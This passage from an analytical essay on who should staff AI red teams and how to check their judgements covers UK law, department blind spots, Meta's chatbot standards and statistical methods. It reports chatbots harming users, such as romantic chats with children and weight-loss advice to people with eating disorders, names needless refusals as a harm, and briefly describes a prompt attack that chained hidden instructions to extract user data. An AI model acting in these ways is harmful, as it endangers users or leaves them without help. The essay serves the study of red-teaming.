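Parliament has begun to change this. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* received Royal Assent on 29 April 2026, and its sections on technology testing took effect on 29 June. They allow the Secretary of State to make regulations giving authorised testers a defence to a list of offences, but the defence will not exist until both Houses approve those regulations. As of December 2026, ministers do not appear to have made any, so a company's red team still has no testing defence to rely on.

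Working for an AI company won't be enough to qualify for the defence once it exists. AISI expects the government to authorise a small number of organisations, such as AI developers and charities, under strict conditions. AISI plans to help design safeguards that stop material leaking, set limits on the testing and protect the researchers' wellbeing. The Act lets ministers attach conditions to an authorisation, withdraw it, charge fees, and make some breaches an offence punishable by a fine.

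The list of offences also differs across the UK. For England and Wales, it includes creating a fake intimate image of an adult. Scotland's list covers disclosing intimate images or threatening to, but not creating them. Northern Ireland's list has no intimate-image offence. A team with staff in London and Belfast could not assume that one authorisation covers both offices equally, though ministers can amend the lists. The authorisation also would not protect a colleague in another country who opened the same file.

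Some text is also illegal to possess, including advice on how to sexually abuse children, so testing a chatbot instead of an image generator doesn't avoid the problem. The team needs advice from a criminal lawyer before any test in this area begins, and a written procedure for handling illegal material that turns up by accident in other tests.

The new scheme permits testing but doesn't require it. Digital Watch's *UK moves to curb AI-generated child abuse imagery with pre-release testing* reported that Rani Govender of the NSPCC, a British children's charity, welcomed the reform but said testing should be mandatory. Her objection seems right insofar as a company with reason to fear the result could otherwise choose not to apply. But compulsory testing would expose many more people to the material, which is presumably why the government wants to start with a few organisations.

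### The argument for putting lawyers on red teams

Effoduh argues that lawyers should be core members of red teams, not consultants who arrive afterwards. One reason is their legal knowledge, especially of privacy law and of how laws differ between countries. Germany, the United States, Singapore and India treat hate speech differently, for example, so the same output can have different legal consequences in each country. Lawyers are also practised at looking for the weak point in an opponent's case, and Effoduh thinks this skill carries over to attacking a model.

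DLA Piper's *Legal red teaming, one year in* (2025) makes a similar case from commercial practice. The law firm argues that a system can work as intended and still break the law, and that technical teams often cannot foresee legal problems because these depend on where and how people use the system. It also points out that accurate outputs can be unlawful. For example, a tester who checks only for falsehoods would pass a chatbot that reveals a stranger's real medical history. The firm reports that companies often bring in legal testing at the last minute, when changes cost the most.

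DLA Piper sells legal red teaming, and its paper draws on work for paying clients, so it has a commercial interest in persuading companies that they need the service. Effoduh's evidence comes from one exercise. Neither source compares teams with and without lawyers, and nobody seems to have measured how many additional harms lawyers find. Without that evidence, the case for including lawyers for their habits of mind is weak, because security engineers also attack systems professionally. The case for including them for their legal knowledge is much better. A tester who doesn't know that libel requires publication won't record who would have read the answer, and one who doesn't know that possessing certain material is an offence may save it.

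That argument supports hiring lawyers with specific expertise. In the table of missing knowledge, "Legal" is as vague an entry as "Hindi" was, because a specialist in American contract law may know little about English libel or Norwegian data protection law. The entry should name the country and the field of law.

### Lawful outputs that injure people

In 2023 the National Eating Disorders Association, an American charity, withdrew a chatbot called Tessa after people reported that it was giving weight-loss advice, such as counting calories and weighing yourself regularly. The advice was probably lawful, and a doctor might give it to a patient who needs to lose weight. But it could encourage a person recovering from anorexia to return to the behaviour that makes up the illness. A legal review that looked for prohibited statements would have missed this harm.

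Ethical training teaches a tester to analyse such a case without a statute, for example by distinguishing harm from offence, as the philosopher Joel Feinberg did in *Harm to Others* (1984) and *Offense to Others* (1985). For Feinberg, harming someone means wrongfully setting back their interests, such as health, livelihood or reputation. Offence is an unpleasant state of mind, like disgust or shock, which may pass and leave those interests intact. Tessa's advice could harm users without offending any of them, while a crude joke about religion that a user asked for may offend a colleague who reads the transcript but harm nobody.

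Testers may find it useful to write down whose interest the output sets back and how. If they can't say, the output may still matter as offence. Feinberg would then ask how intense and lasting the offence is, how easily people could avoid it, and whether they had knowingly chosen to risk it. Testers who don't belong to the group concerned can misjudge the harm, because an insult that looks like mere offence to an outsider may be part of a pattern that drives people out of a school or a job.

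### Weighing refusals against answers

A red team that counts only harmful answers will tend to favour a model that refuses. Suppose someone asks the marriage assistant how to tell whether a phone has tracking software. Most people who ask are probably worried about their own phone, and some live with a violent partner. A few may be stalkers who want to know how a victim would find the software.

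Let *p* be the share of askers who would misuse the answer, *h* the average extra harm the answer lets each of them do, and *b* the average benefit to each of the other askers. On a simple count, answering does more harm than good only if *p* × *h* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *b*. If 2% of askers are stalkers, the average harm per stalker has to be more than 49 times the average benefit per honest user. *h* is small if the stalker already knows the information, because it counts only the harm the answer adds.

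No team will have exact figures, but writing the comparison down helps testers see what they are assuming. One may think 2% of askers are dangerous while another thinks 30% are. Someone trained in ethics should also notice that the calculation allows many small conveniences to outweigh one death, and leaves out the fact that the people who bear the risk never agreed to it. A better answer can often reduce the conflict. Here the assistant could explain how to check the phone, warn that removing the software may alert whoever installed it, and give the number of a domestic violence service.

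Legal advice may bias this judgement towards refusal. A company's lawyer represents the company, and a user injured by an answer might sue it, while a user who was refused help will rarely have a claim. The woman with the violent partner is still worse off after a refusal, so someone on the team has to count that as a harm.

### Handling disagreement about values

Ethical training doesn't make a person's verdicts reliable. Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman found in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012) that the order of a set of moral puzzles affected the judgements of professional philosophers, including specialists in ethics, about as much as it affected other people's. A company should therefore be wary of hiring an ethicist to give verdicts. The training is more useful for working out what a disagreement is about.

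Suppose two testers review an assistant's reply to parents who want their adult daughter to end a relationship. The reply suggests a calm family conversation. One tester considers this ordinary help, and the other considers it help with coercion. The team should first find out whether they disagree about facts. If the second tester believes that such conversations often lead to threats or confinement, a caseworker who has worked with such families can say whether that is right, and the testers may then agree.

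They may instead differ about how much say parents should have in an adult child's marriage. The philosopher John Rawls argued in *Political Liberalism* (1993) that reasonable people who think carefully and in good faith will go on disagreeing about questions like this. Neither more evidence nor asking the more senior tester will resolve the disagreement. The team can still look for limits that both accept, such as a rule that the assistant never helps parents threaten a daughter, lock her in or take her phone. Within those limits, the company has to choose knowingly how the assistant responds. The red team's report should set out both positions with their reasons, because averaging one tester's "harmless" and the other's "severe" into "moderate" would record a verdict that neither holds.

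## What trust and safety, legal and compliance staff bring

A company trying to fill the gaps in the marriage assistant's table would probably look first to its trust and safety, legal, compliance and security departments, which all deal with some kind of harm already. Majumdar and colleagues think technical teams are best at investigating flaws in a model, while policy experts can spot conflicts with regulation, ethicists can raise clashes of values, and domain specialists can assess real-world effects. These roles don't match departments exactly. Each department's training also leads its staff to pay more attention to some harms than others, which is a separate influence from the organisational dynamics that Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) study in *Organization Matters*.

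### Trust and safety staff

Of the four departments, trust and safety does the work most like harm evaluation. Moderators review what users report, policy managers write the rules, and investigators trace the people behind fraud or abuse. Gillespie and colleagues note that red teams and content moderators worry about very similar categories, including hate speech, self-harm, child abuse and misinformation. According to the same essay, the more than 50 experts OpenAI recruited to test GPT-4 before its release in March 2023 came mainly from trust and safety and cybersecurity.

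People who have worked in trust and safety for years know how abuse looks in practice. An experienced moderator knows, for example, that scammers try to move a victim to a private app early on, and that users respell a slur once a filter blocks it. Testers can't easily learn this from a book, and it helps a red team write realistic prompts.

The job also teaches staff to think in categories. The Trust & Safety Professional Association, a membership body for the field, publishes a curriculum that covers creating and enforcing policy, running moderation teams and measuring the quality of their decisions. A moderator with a long queue has to decide quickly whether a post breaks a rule, so harm that fits no category or that nobody reports gets little attention. Moderators also tend to judge one post at a time, whereas a chatbot can isolate a grieving user over several weeks with replies that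 each look kind.

In the rater studies described earlier, Google's trust and safety experts judged chatbot conversations more strictly than a diverse group did, while raters trained in safety policy judged some biased images more leniently. Policy training may make people strict about harms the policy covers explicitly and lenient about those it doesn't mention, although neither study tested that explanation. For the marriage assistant, trust and safety staff could contribute knowledge of harassment and romance scams, but the company would still need people who know about caste and dowry in Tamil Nadu.

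### Lawyers

Lawyers learn to spot facts that could support a legal claim, and in-house lawyers watch especially for claims against their employer. This makes them alert to false statements, private data and promises that a court might enforce. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada liable after its website chatbot wrongly told a customer that he could claim a bereavement fare after travelling. A lawyer reviewing that reply would have wanted to check it against the airline's terms, while a moderator would probably have passed it because it was polite and broke no rule on abuse.

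The same training gives lawyers less reason to look for harms that nobody can sue over, such as the weight-loss advice from the eating disorder chatbot. Experience at social media companies may add another blind spot. Section 230, a US law from 1996, generally protects online services from liability for what their users post, so lawyers at these companies are used to treating harmful material as someone else's speech. It is harder to treat a chatbot's reply that way. The protection also has limits for social media. In May 2024, a court rejected Meta's Section 230 defence in a child safety case brought by New Mexico, according to Tech Policy Press' *Attorney General Raúl Torrez on What's Next in New Mexico's Case*.

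### Compliance staff

Compliance staff prepare for questions like those in the US Department of Justice's *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs*. Prosecutors use it to ask whether a company's compliance programme is well designed, has enough resources and authority, and works in practice. In 2024, the department added questions about managing the risks of AI.

Preparing for such questions teaches people to look for missing approvals, undocumented exceptions and unfixed problems. On a red team, a compliance officer might notice that someone lowered a severity rating the day before launch without giving a reason, or that a finding from March was still open in September. These are signs that the company isn't listening to its testers, and the testers may be too busy with the next product to see them.

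But a complete record can still contain poor judgement. A compliance officer can confirm that three reviewers signed off the Tamil results without knowing whether any of them reads Tamil. Newer qualifications help only in part. For example, the International Association of Privacy Professionals offers a certificate in AI governance, with a multiple-choice exam on the relevant laws and standards and on governing AI development and use. Someone who passes should know when a company needs an impact assessment, but the exam can't show whether they would recognise a dowry demand.

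### Security staff

Security staff learn to get past defences. The exam for the OSCP, a widely held hacking qualification, gives candidates just under 24 hours to break into a set of machines. People with this background are good at combining small weaknesses. In one operation that Bullwinkel and colleagues describe, the testers used prompts in a language with little training data to identify a system's internal functions. They used hidden instructions to make the system write a script that ran those functions, and executed it to extract private user data. Moderators and lawyers would be unlikely to find this attack.

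Security reference works tend to assume an attacker. In November 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2026) released a draft guide that classifies attacks on AI partly by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. This classification suits data theft, but it doesn't fit a distressed user who receives dangerous advice, because that user isn't attacking anything. The software security organisation OWASP (2025) covers team composition, ethical boundaries and regional differences in its guide to red teaming generative AI. However, these sections all begin on two pages near the end, after about forty pages mostly about risks, threat models and techniques.

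Some practitioners don't consider prompting a chatbot for social harms to be real red teaming. *Red Teaming in the Public Interest* traces public red teaming of generative AI to both security testing and public concerns such as content moderation, so the disagreement may partly reflect two professions' different ideas of what a test is. A security engineer who holds the narrower view could do excellent work on the marriage assistant's login system without addressing any row of the table.

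### Four departments reading one reply

Suppose a woman in Chennai tells the marriage assistant that she is secretly seeing a man from a lower caste and that her brothers sometimes search her phone. She asks how to tell her family. The assistant suggests inviting him to a relaxed family dinner and saves the conversation so she can return to it.

| Department | What its staff would probably check | What they might request |
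|---|---|---|
| Trust and safety | Whether the exchange breaks the rules on threats or abuse | A helpline number |
| Legal | Whether the company may store details of her relationship, and whether it could be liable for the advice | A consent notice and a disclaimer |
| Compliance | Whether someone approved the storage of such conversations | A record of the approval |
| Security | Whether another person could open the saved conversation | A lock on the chat history |

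All four requests are sensible, and the lock could protect her if her brothers search the phone again. But none of them addresses the dinner, which may be the most dangerous part of the reply. A moderator or engineer might well notice that danger, perhaps because of something in their own life, but the company can't assume this from their job title. Someone who has supported couples under threat would be much more likely to ask what her brothers might do before suggesting that she introduce him.

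### Applying a policy and judging one

Trust and safety, legal and compliance staff are used to working from written rules. A moderator applying a policy checks whether a reply fits a description in it. Judging the policy itself requires asking who could still get hurt if everyone followed it perfectly.

Being good at applying a rule doesn't make someone good at noticing harm that the rule allows. Companies often check moderators' work by giving two of them the same items and measuring how often they agree. If the rule allows a harmful reply, two careful moderators will both pass it, and their agreement will count as high quality.

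Red teams need policies. Bullwinkel and colleagues argue that harm can be so subjective that judging it requires a detailed policy covering a wide range of scenarios, and without one each tester would rely on intuition. A practical compromise is to have testers record both whether the policy allows a reply and whether they think it would harm someone. A form with space only for the first answer leaves them nowhere to record a problem with the policy. Replies marked "allowed" and "harmful" should go to the people who write the policy.

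### Meta's "GenAI: Content Risk Standards"

In August 2025 Reuters described an internal Meta document of more than 200 pages, "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", which defined what chatbot behaviour staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when building and training the company's AI products. According to the document, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including the chief ethicist, had approved it. The Reuters report, published by Global News as *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*, quoted a passage that allowed a chatbot to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual."

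The document allowed a chatbot to compliment a child's attractiveness, but not to describe a child under 13 in terms that indicated sexual desirability. A chatbot could write a paragraph arguing that Black people are less intelligent than white people, but it could not dehumanise them. It could also state that a living member of the British royal family had a sexually transmitted infection, a claim the document called "verifiably false", as long as it added a disclaimer.

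A contractor who applied these standards correctly would have marked a romantic reply to a child as acceptable, so training the contractor to apply them more accurately would not have helped the child.

Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and removed the passages allowing such conversations with children after Reuters asked about them. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, said the conversations should never have been allowed and acknowledged that the company had enforced its ban on them inconsistently. Meta had not revised other passages that Reuters had raised, and it declined to provide the updated document. In a statement quoted in Engadget's *An internal Meta AI document said chatbots could have 'sensual' conversations*, the company distinguished its policies from "hundreds of examples, notes, and annotations" that teams had written while working through hypothetical cases. It called the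 examples in question erroneous and inconsistent with the policies.

This defence may be true, but it offers limited reassurance. People who apply a long policy often rely on its examples, because examples settle cases that the general wording leaves open. If the examples contradicted the policy, somebody should have noticed before a journalist did.

### Missing expertise or commercial pressure

One possible explanation is that the approvers lacked the relevant knowledge. A person who abuses a child often starts with flattery and emotional closeness, and introduces sexual talk later. Child protection specialists know this pattern, so they would probably object to romantic conversation itself. The rule instead depended on how explicit the words were and whether the child was under 13, which gives this explanation some support. Reuters' list of approvers also doesn't mention child safety staff,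 although the list may be incomplete.

The passage on race suggests a different gap in expertise. Evelyn Douek, a Stanford law professor who studies how technology companies regulate speech, told Reuters that allowing a user to post troubling content differs from producing it. A platform may have reasons to leave up a user's offensive argument, such as a commitment to free expression, but those reasons are much weaker when the company's own product writes the argument. Staff who had spent years deciding which posts to remove could have applied the same standard to the product's output without noticing this difference. The race passage also seems unlikely to have earned Meta much money.

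However, Meta did employ people who knew about child safety. A spokesperson said in Axios' *New Mexico emerges as a hub for kids online safety* (2025) that the company hires child safety experts, and court documents show some of them objecting to a product that let adults make romantic AI characters under 18. In January 2024, Meta's head of child safety policy wrote that creating and marketing such a product was not "advisable or defensible". The global head of safety agreed that staff should push to block these characters because "it sexualizes minors". Both messages are quoted in DZRH News' *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* (2026), which carries a Reuters report on New Mexico's court filing.

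The same filing supports the other explanation, commercial pressure. According to a summary of a February 2024 meeting, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wanted the approach to be "less restrictive than proposed". In March an employee wrote that staff had "pushed hard" for parental controls but that the generative AI group's leaders had refused, citing a decision by Zuckerberg. Nick Clegg, then head of global policy, warned in an email about the reputation Meta's products would get if teenagers mainly used the companions for sexual conversations. According to Engadget's summary of a Wall Street Journal report, Zuckerberg had criticised staff after the 2023 DEF CON event for making the chatbots too cautious.

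Meta disputes this account. It told the Journal that Zuckerberg had not resisted adding safeguards, and it accused New Mexico's attorney general of "cherry-picking" documents. Stone pointed out that even the selected messages show Zuckerberg wanted to keep explicit companions from younger users and stop adults from creating under-18 characters for romance. The documents cited in the filing include no messages that Zuckerberg wrote, so the evidence of his views comes from other employees' reports. The documents also don't prove a financial motive, since the meeting summary explains the looser approach in terms of choice and "non-censorship".

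A more serious limitation is that these messages don't concern the "Content Risk Standards". They show that safety staff recognised harms in Meta's companion chatbots and that some of their recommendations failed, which is good evidence that some people at Meta had the relevant knowledge. They don't show whether those people ever saw the passage on romantic conversations with children, or whether an approver objected to it.

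Approvers may also have signed the document without reading the passage. Perhaps they reviewed the general rules and somebody added the examples later, which would be consistent with Meta's statement. In a September 2025 letter to Zuckerberg, US Senator Edward Markey (2025) asked how Meta produced and approved the document, how examples entered it, and whether employees who did red teaming had access to it or used it. The document's version history and the approvers' comments would probably show what happened, but they aren't in the public evidence.

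Later court cases haven't settled the question either. A New Mexico jury returned a $375 million verdict that Meta had hidden the full scope of its apps' mental health harms, and a judge later ordered a further $567 million in connection with measures to protect young users (Law360, *Meta Owes Another $567M To Address Harm To NM Kids*). *Meta largely fails to protect kids from AI chatbots* reports that the trial included internal tests in which Meta's chatbots often failed to protect minors. In a separate Tennessee case, a former Meta executive for responsible innovation testified that Zuckerberg had disregarded a warning about cosmetic surgery filters and teenagers, but also described employees as generally well intentioned (Law360, *Zuckerberg Waved Off Filter Criticism, Tenn. Jury Hears*). That testimony fits a pattern of unheeded advice, but it concerns a different product.

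The evidence that expertise was ignored is fairly strong for the companion chatbots of early 2024. For the standards document, either explanation, or both, could be right. Someone assessing another company's red team should therefore ask who reviewed a particular rule, what that person knew about the harm, and whether they objected, because a list of the departments that approved the policy doesn't include this information.

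### What Microsoft's red team needed from specialists

Bullwinkel and colleagues reviewed the work of Microsoft's red team on 100 products. In "multiple operations", they relied on subject matter experts to assess content that neither the team nor a language model could. The review doesn't give the number of these operations or describe cases where a specialist overturned the team's first verdict, so it doesn't show how often the team would have been wrong without specialists.

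The review treats cultural competence as a separate need. The team tested Microsoft's Phi-3.5 language models in English, Chinese, Spanish and Dutch. Although the models' safety training was only in English, their refusals and resistance to attempts to bypass safeguards carried over surprisingly well to the other three. However, those three languages have far more text online than most, and Bullwinkel and colleagues say that less-resourced languages need further study.

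A model can also refuse a request consistently in four languages even if everyone involved uses one culture's idea of what to refuse. The review recommends that people of diverse backgrounds and expertise work together to develop tests that redefine harm for different political and cultural contexts. A Tamil speaker, for example, would help decide what counts as a failure, not just check a translation.

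Bullwinkel and colleagues also include emotional intelligence among the human skills that red teaming needs. One of their example questions is whether an output makes the tester feel uncomfortable. Discomfort is a good reason to look more closely, but early content moderation showed that it is an unreliable way to judge whether something is harmful. The tester also has to work out how someone in a different situation might read the same output.

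### What NIST and the EU ask of evaluators

Official guidance recommends mixed expertise but doesn't create a general licence or qualification for red-teamers. In its July 2024 generative AI profile, AI 600-1, NIST advises that, for best results, red teams should have "domain expertise, and awareness of socio-cultural aspects" of the setting where people will use the system. NIST also links the quality of a red team's results to its members' background and expertise, and recommends that people who run structured feedback exercises, such as red teaming, not be directly involved in developing the same model.

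The profile sets no minimum training or experience, so a company could claim to follow it without checking its team's cultural knowledge. The advice may also change, because the profile is a companion to NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework*, a voluntary guide from 2023 that the agency was revising in 2026.

The safety and security chapter of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, applies to signatories whose most capable models could pose large-scale risks, which EU law calls systemic risks. These companies commit to evaluation teams that combine technical AI expertise with expertise in the risk being evaluated. The code gives examples of suitable qualifications: a doctorate, recognised publications or equivalent experience; having developed a published or widely used evaluation method for the risk; or three years of applied work in a directly relevant field.

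Accepting applied work as a qualification is helpful because it could admit people without an academic career, such as a caseworker with twenty years' experience of dowry disputes or a moderator who has specialised in child abuse content. These qualifications are still only a rough guide to judgement, and three years of applying one policy may teach someone very little about its faults.

The code's requirement for qualified evaluators also doesn't cover every harm. Signatories must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over AI; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They must consider others, including risks to fundamental rights, but the requirement applies to these only if the company identifies them as systemic risks. Caste bias in a marriage assistant might never qualify. Meta declined to sign the code in July 2025.

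### The case for using employees

Even so, a company need not hand the whole job to outsiders. Gillespie and colleagues doubt that technical understanding is sufficient, but they still expect employees to have it. Such understanding helps a red team avoid wasted effort. Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that a small model may be unable to decode a request disguised in an encoding such as base64, so attacking it that way would probably teach the team nothing. A larger model may decode the request and comply. Bullwinkel and colleagues also found that larger models in Microsoft's Phi-3 series generally followed instructions better, a useful trait that may make them easier to manipulate.

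Employees can also often see more of the product than outside testers, who may receive only a chat window and a password. An employee can look up which databases the assistant reads, what the filter removed and what changed since the last version. This matters because many failures come from how the parts interact. If the marriage assistant ranks Dalit candidates lower, an employee may be able to find out whether the bias comes from the language model, the matchmaking data or a setting somebody chose.

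Trust and safety staff also bring knowledge of past abuse. Their archive of complaints can show how users phrase threats, which scams return every year and which earlier fixes failed. Privacy rules may prevent the company from sharing those records with outsiders. The archive has gaps, since people who distrust the company or fear their relatives may never complain.

Employees are also better placed to get faults fixed. Microsoft's red team found that a video-processing service used an outdated version of FFmpeg, a common media program, which could have let an attacker reach internal resources. The service's engineers updated the program and isolated it from the network. The red team's colleagues could understand the finding and test the result.

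This advantage is smaller for contested harms. Engineers can replace an old program without debating whether the flaw is bad, but changing how an assistant advises parents about an interfaith relationship requires deciding what it should do instead. Employees who know the product can explain which changes are possible and check whether the next version brings the problem back, but they still need someone who understands those families to judge whether the new advice is safe.

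## Testing whether the team's judgements are sound

Job titles and qualifications only suggest who might judge an AI's output well. A company can check its red team's judgements directly by having outside domain experts rate the same outputs, with neither group seeing the other's ratings.

### A blind comparison

Suppose the company behind the marriage assistant picks 200 replies for this test. It should include many that the red team passed, since a sample of only flagged replies can't show what the team misses. Both groups receive the same conversations and the same facts about the user, and both judge whether each reply would harm someone.

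For *Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics* (2025), researchers split seven Korean lawyers into two groups, gave both groups the same AI-written legal reasoning to assess, and did not let the groups communicate. The lawyers also didn't know how the researchers would turn their answers into a score. Withholding the scoring method is a sensible precaution for a red team too, because its members may care how the score comes out.

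The marriage assistant's results might look like this.

| | Experts: harmful | Experts: harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red team: harmful | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| Red team: harmless | 30 | 130 | 160 |
| Total | 60 | 140 | 200 |

The groups agree on 160 of the 200 replies, or 80%. But even a red team that passed every reply without reading it would agree with the experts on 140, or 70%.

Cohen's kappa is a measure that corrects for agreement by chance. The red team calls 20% of the replies harmful and the experts call 30% harmful. If both groups gave verdicts at random at those rates, they would agree on "harmful" 6% of the time (0.2 × 0.3) and on "harmless" 56% of the time (0.8 × 0.7), which makes 62% in total. Kappa divides the agreement beyond chance by the most that was possible:

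κ = (0.80 − 0.62) / (1 − 0.62) ≈ 0.47

Perfect agreement gives a kappa of 1, and the team that passes everything gets 0. People usually describe 0.47 as moderate.

The company should worry more about the 30 replies in the bottom left of the table, which the red team missed out of the 60 that the experts flagged. Because the experts flagged only 60 replies, the team's true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 38% to 62%. Kappa doesn't distinguish misses from false alarms. If the 10 and the 30 were swapped, kappa would still be 0.47, but the team would have missed only 10 of the experts' 40 flags, and its main fault would be excessive caution.

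Kappa is also unreliable when almost all the replies are harmless, a problem that *From Judgments to Issues* (2026) points out for any test where most items get the same rating. If each group flags five of 200 replies, two of them the same, kappa is about 0.38. If one expert then changes one verdict from harmless to harmful to match the red team's, kappa rises to 0.53. Adding replies that are likely to be harmful makes kappa steadier, but the sample then no longer shows how often harm occurs in ordinary use.

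Someone should then read the 30 misses. If most involve dowry or caste in Tamil, the team lacks specific knowledge, and the company can look for people who have it. If the misses are spread across every subject, the team may tolerate more harm than the experts do.

The same exercise can help distinguish a lack of expertise from a lack of independence. The company can compare each tester's blind rating with the rating in the official release record. If testers privately rate a reply as harmful but its official rating is harmless, training them won't help. This only works if testers trust that their managers won't see individual ratings, so someone outside the product's chain of command should keep those ratings.

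### Estimating the harms that nobody found

A blind comparison covers only replies that somebody has already produced. A company can estimate how many harms nobody has provoked yet by having two teams search separately and counting the findings they share. Ecologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to estimate animal populations. They mark the animals they catch, release them, and count how many marked ones turn up in the next catch.

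Say the internal red team finds 40 distinct harms and an outside team finds 30, with 12 in common. Together they have found 58. The outside team found 12 of the internal team's 40, or 30%. If it also found 30% of all the harms that exist, then its 30 findings imply a total of 100:

40 × 30 / 12 = 100

About 42 harms therefore remain unfound.

That figure is very uncertain. Sangnawakij, Lerdsuwansri and colleagues (2026), in *Two-way capture-recapture methods with emphasis on the bootstrap*, describe a standard correction for small samples, which here gives a total of about 97 with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 65 to 129. The number still unfound could therefore be anywhere from about 7 to 71. Even this range may be misleading. The paper also estimates suicides in Cambodia from two newspapers' reports, which also had 12 cases in common. The usual formula gave a range of 300 to 769,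 while a resampling method that performed better in the paper's simulations gave 360 to 941.

The calculation assumes that the product doesn't change between the searches, that the teams work independently, and that every harm is about equally easy to find. Someone must also decide whether two reports describe the same harm. For example, one team may report that the assistant disguises a dowry demand as a gift list, and the other that it helps a groom's family ask for a car. Three more matches would lower the estimated total from 100 to 80, and three fewer would raise it to 133. The company should therefore set the matching rules before anyone sees the lists. The total also depends on how finely the company divides harms. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues make the broader point that red-teamers partly construct harm through their choice of categories.

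Poor matching can make the estimate badly wrong without any visible sign. Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, used the method to estimate how many AI agent actions were missing from logs. With exact record numbers, about 95% of the intervals contained the true count. When Theodoro matched records by what they described, as a red team has to, the share fell to 89% in one setting and 40% in another.

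The assumption most likely to fail for red teams is that all harms are equally easy to find. Suppose the assistant has 200 harms. Fifty are easy to spot, such as open slurs, and 150 require knowledge of caste or family violence that few people on either team have. The internal team finds 30 easy harms and 10 hard ones, while the outside team finds 20 easy and 10 hard. On average, their lists would share about 12 easy harms and fewer than one hard one. The totals and the overlap would look almost the same as before, so the company would again conclude that about 40 harms remained, when the real number was over 140.

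Both teams tend to find the harms that are easiest to find, which inflates the overlap and makes the estimate too low. The estimate also leaves out any type of harm that neither team can recognise. Choosing teams with different backgrounds helps, as long as they don't divide up the work. If one team tests only Hindi and the other only Tamil, their findings will barely overlap and the estimate will be too high.

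The best evidence on accuracy comes from software, where researchers can know the true number of faults. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content*, Briand, El-Emam and colleagues (2001) used inspections by professionals at a NASA centre of several documents, each with 15 to 29 known defects. The estimates of the number of defects were generally too low. With three inspectors, even the best method's estimate was typically 27% too low. Briand and colleagues concluded that at least four inspectors are needed, and recommended a method that allows some defects to be harder to find than others.

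Red-teaming for social harms is probably a worse case, because people can disagree about whether a finding is a harm. A company should have at least four people or teams search separately, and treat the resulting estimate as a rough minimum. A large estimate is a good reason to keep testing, but the company shouldn't stop just because the estimate is small.

Another approach is to plant known faults and count how many the testers catch. A company could hide 20 replies that caseworkers consider dangerous among the ones its red team reviews. Briand and colleagues cite earlier researchers who argued that planted software defects are much easier to find than natural ones, so a good result also calls for caution.

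### Whether experts are a sound yardstick

The blind comparison treats the experts' verdicts as correct, but experts often disagree with each other. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health*, had three psychiatrists rate 360 AI replies to invented mental health messages. The psychiatrists scored each reply from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, after a 90-minute session to align their use of the scale. Reliability for a single rater ranged from 0.09 to 0.30 across the eight qualities, where 1 is perfect and anything below 0.40 counts as poor. Overall, only about 27% of the variation in scores reflected differences between the replies. The psychiatrists disagreed most on replies about hallucinations and suicide, and least on replies about ADHD.

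Much of the psychiatrists' disagreement was systematic. One psychiatrist gave 92% of replies a 2 for clarity about the limits of AI, because they didn't explicitly remind the user that they came from an AI and not a professional. Another thought it was enough for a reply to suggest professional help and not claim to be therapy. The first psychiatrist gave a 2 to 163 of the 170 replies that the second gave a 4.

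Three psychiatrists trained in the United States can't represent their profession. The paper is also inconsistent about whether a harm score of 5 means the most harm or the least, so it is hard to tell which of them considered the replies most dangerous. The paper is still a serious warning against hiring one psychiatrist and treating their verdicts as the truth.

Clinicians agreed much more closely in Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026), *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*. Six clinicians assessed 90 simulated chatbot conversations, with three rating each one. Their reliability was 0.77 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure related to kappa that allows more than two raters. All three gave the same rating in about 75% of 450 judgements.

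The form probably helped the clinicians agree, because it had 30 specific items. Its guidelines covered points such as whether the chatbot asked a clear, direct question about suicidal thoughts, which is easier to agree on than a score out of five for empathy. However, all six clinicians worked for Spring Health, the company that developed the test, and had trained together on it. They didn't know which chatbot they were rating, but they may have shared the company's view of good care, so their high agreement doesn't show that clinicians elsewhere would agree.

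The largest of these studies, *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026), covers general medicine. It analysed 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians on whether AI replies met particular criteria. The physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases. Differences in strictness between physicians explained only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, far less than the psychiatrists' results would suggest. This may be because yes-or-no questions about specific criteria leave less room for a personal standard, but the two studies differ in too many ways to be sure.

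The odds of disagreement were more than twice as high when a conversation lacked context or was ambiguously worded. Real medical uncertainty made no difference. A company can therefore reduce disagreement by giving raters more information, but probably not by much, since missing context and ambiguous wording explained only about 3% of the variation.

Lawyers may be no more consistent than doctors. In *LEXam* (2025), three legal experts scored 50 exam answers from 0 to 10. Their scores correlated fairly well (0.70) but differed by nearly two points on average, and their weighted kappa, a measure of agreement that penalises large gaps more than small ones, was only 0.49. Experts may therefore agree on which of two replies is worse but disagree on whether either is bad enough to delay a release.

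A company should use at least three experts and measure how well they agree with each other before judging its red team against them. The red team's kappa of 0.47 with the experts is nearly as good as another expert's if the experts' kappa with each other is 0.5, but well short of that if theirs is 0.8.

Comparing a red team's ratings with the average of several experts' ratings can make the team look better than it is, because averaging smooths out individual quirks. *What Users Cannot See* (2026), a study of emotional support from chatbots, warns that a rater can agree with the experts' average more closely than the experts agree with each other without being any better than they are. To avoid this problem when testing an AI judge, *LEXam* left out one expert at a time and checked whether the AI or that expert came closer to the average of the other two. The same check would work for a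 red team.

### Telling error from principled disagreement

Some of the 30 missed replies will be mistakes by the red team, and others may reflect a difference in values. The first step is to check whether both groups were judging the same situation. One rater may have pictured a confident woman of 35 and another a frightened girl of 17. If the raters agree once they are told the user's age, neither of them was wrong.

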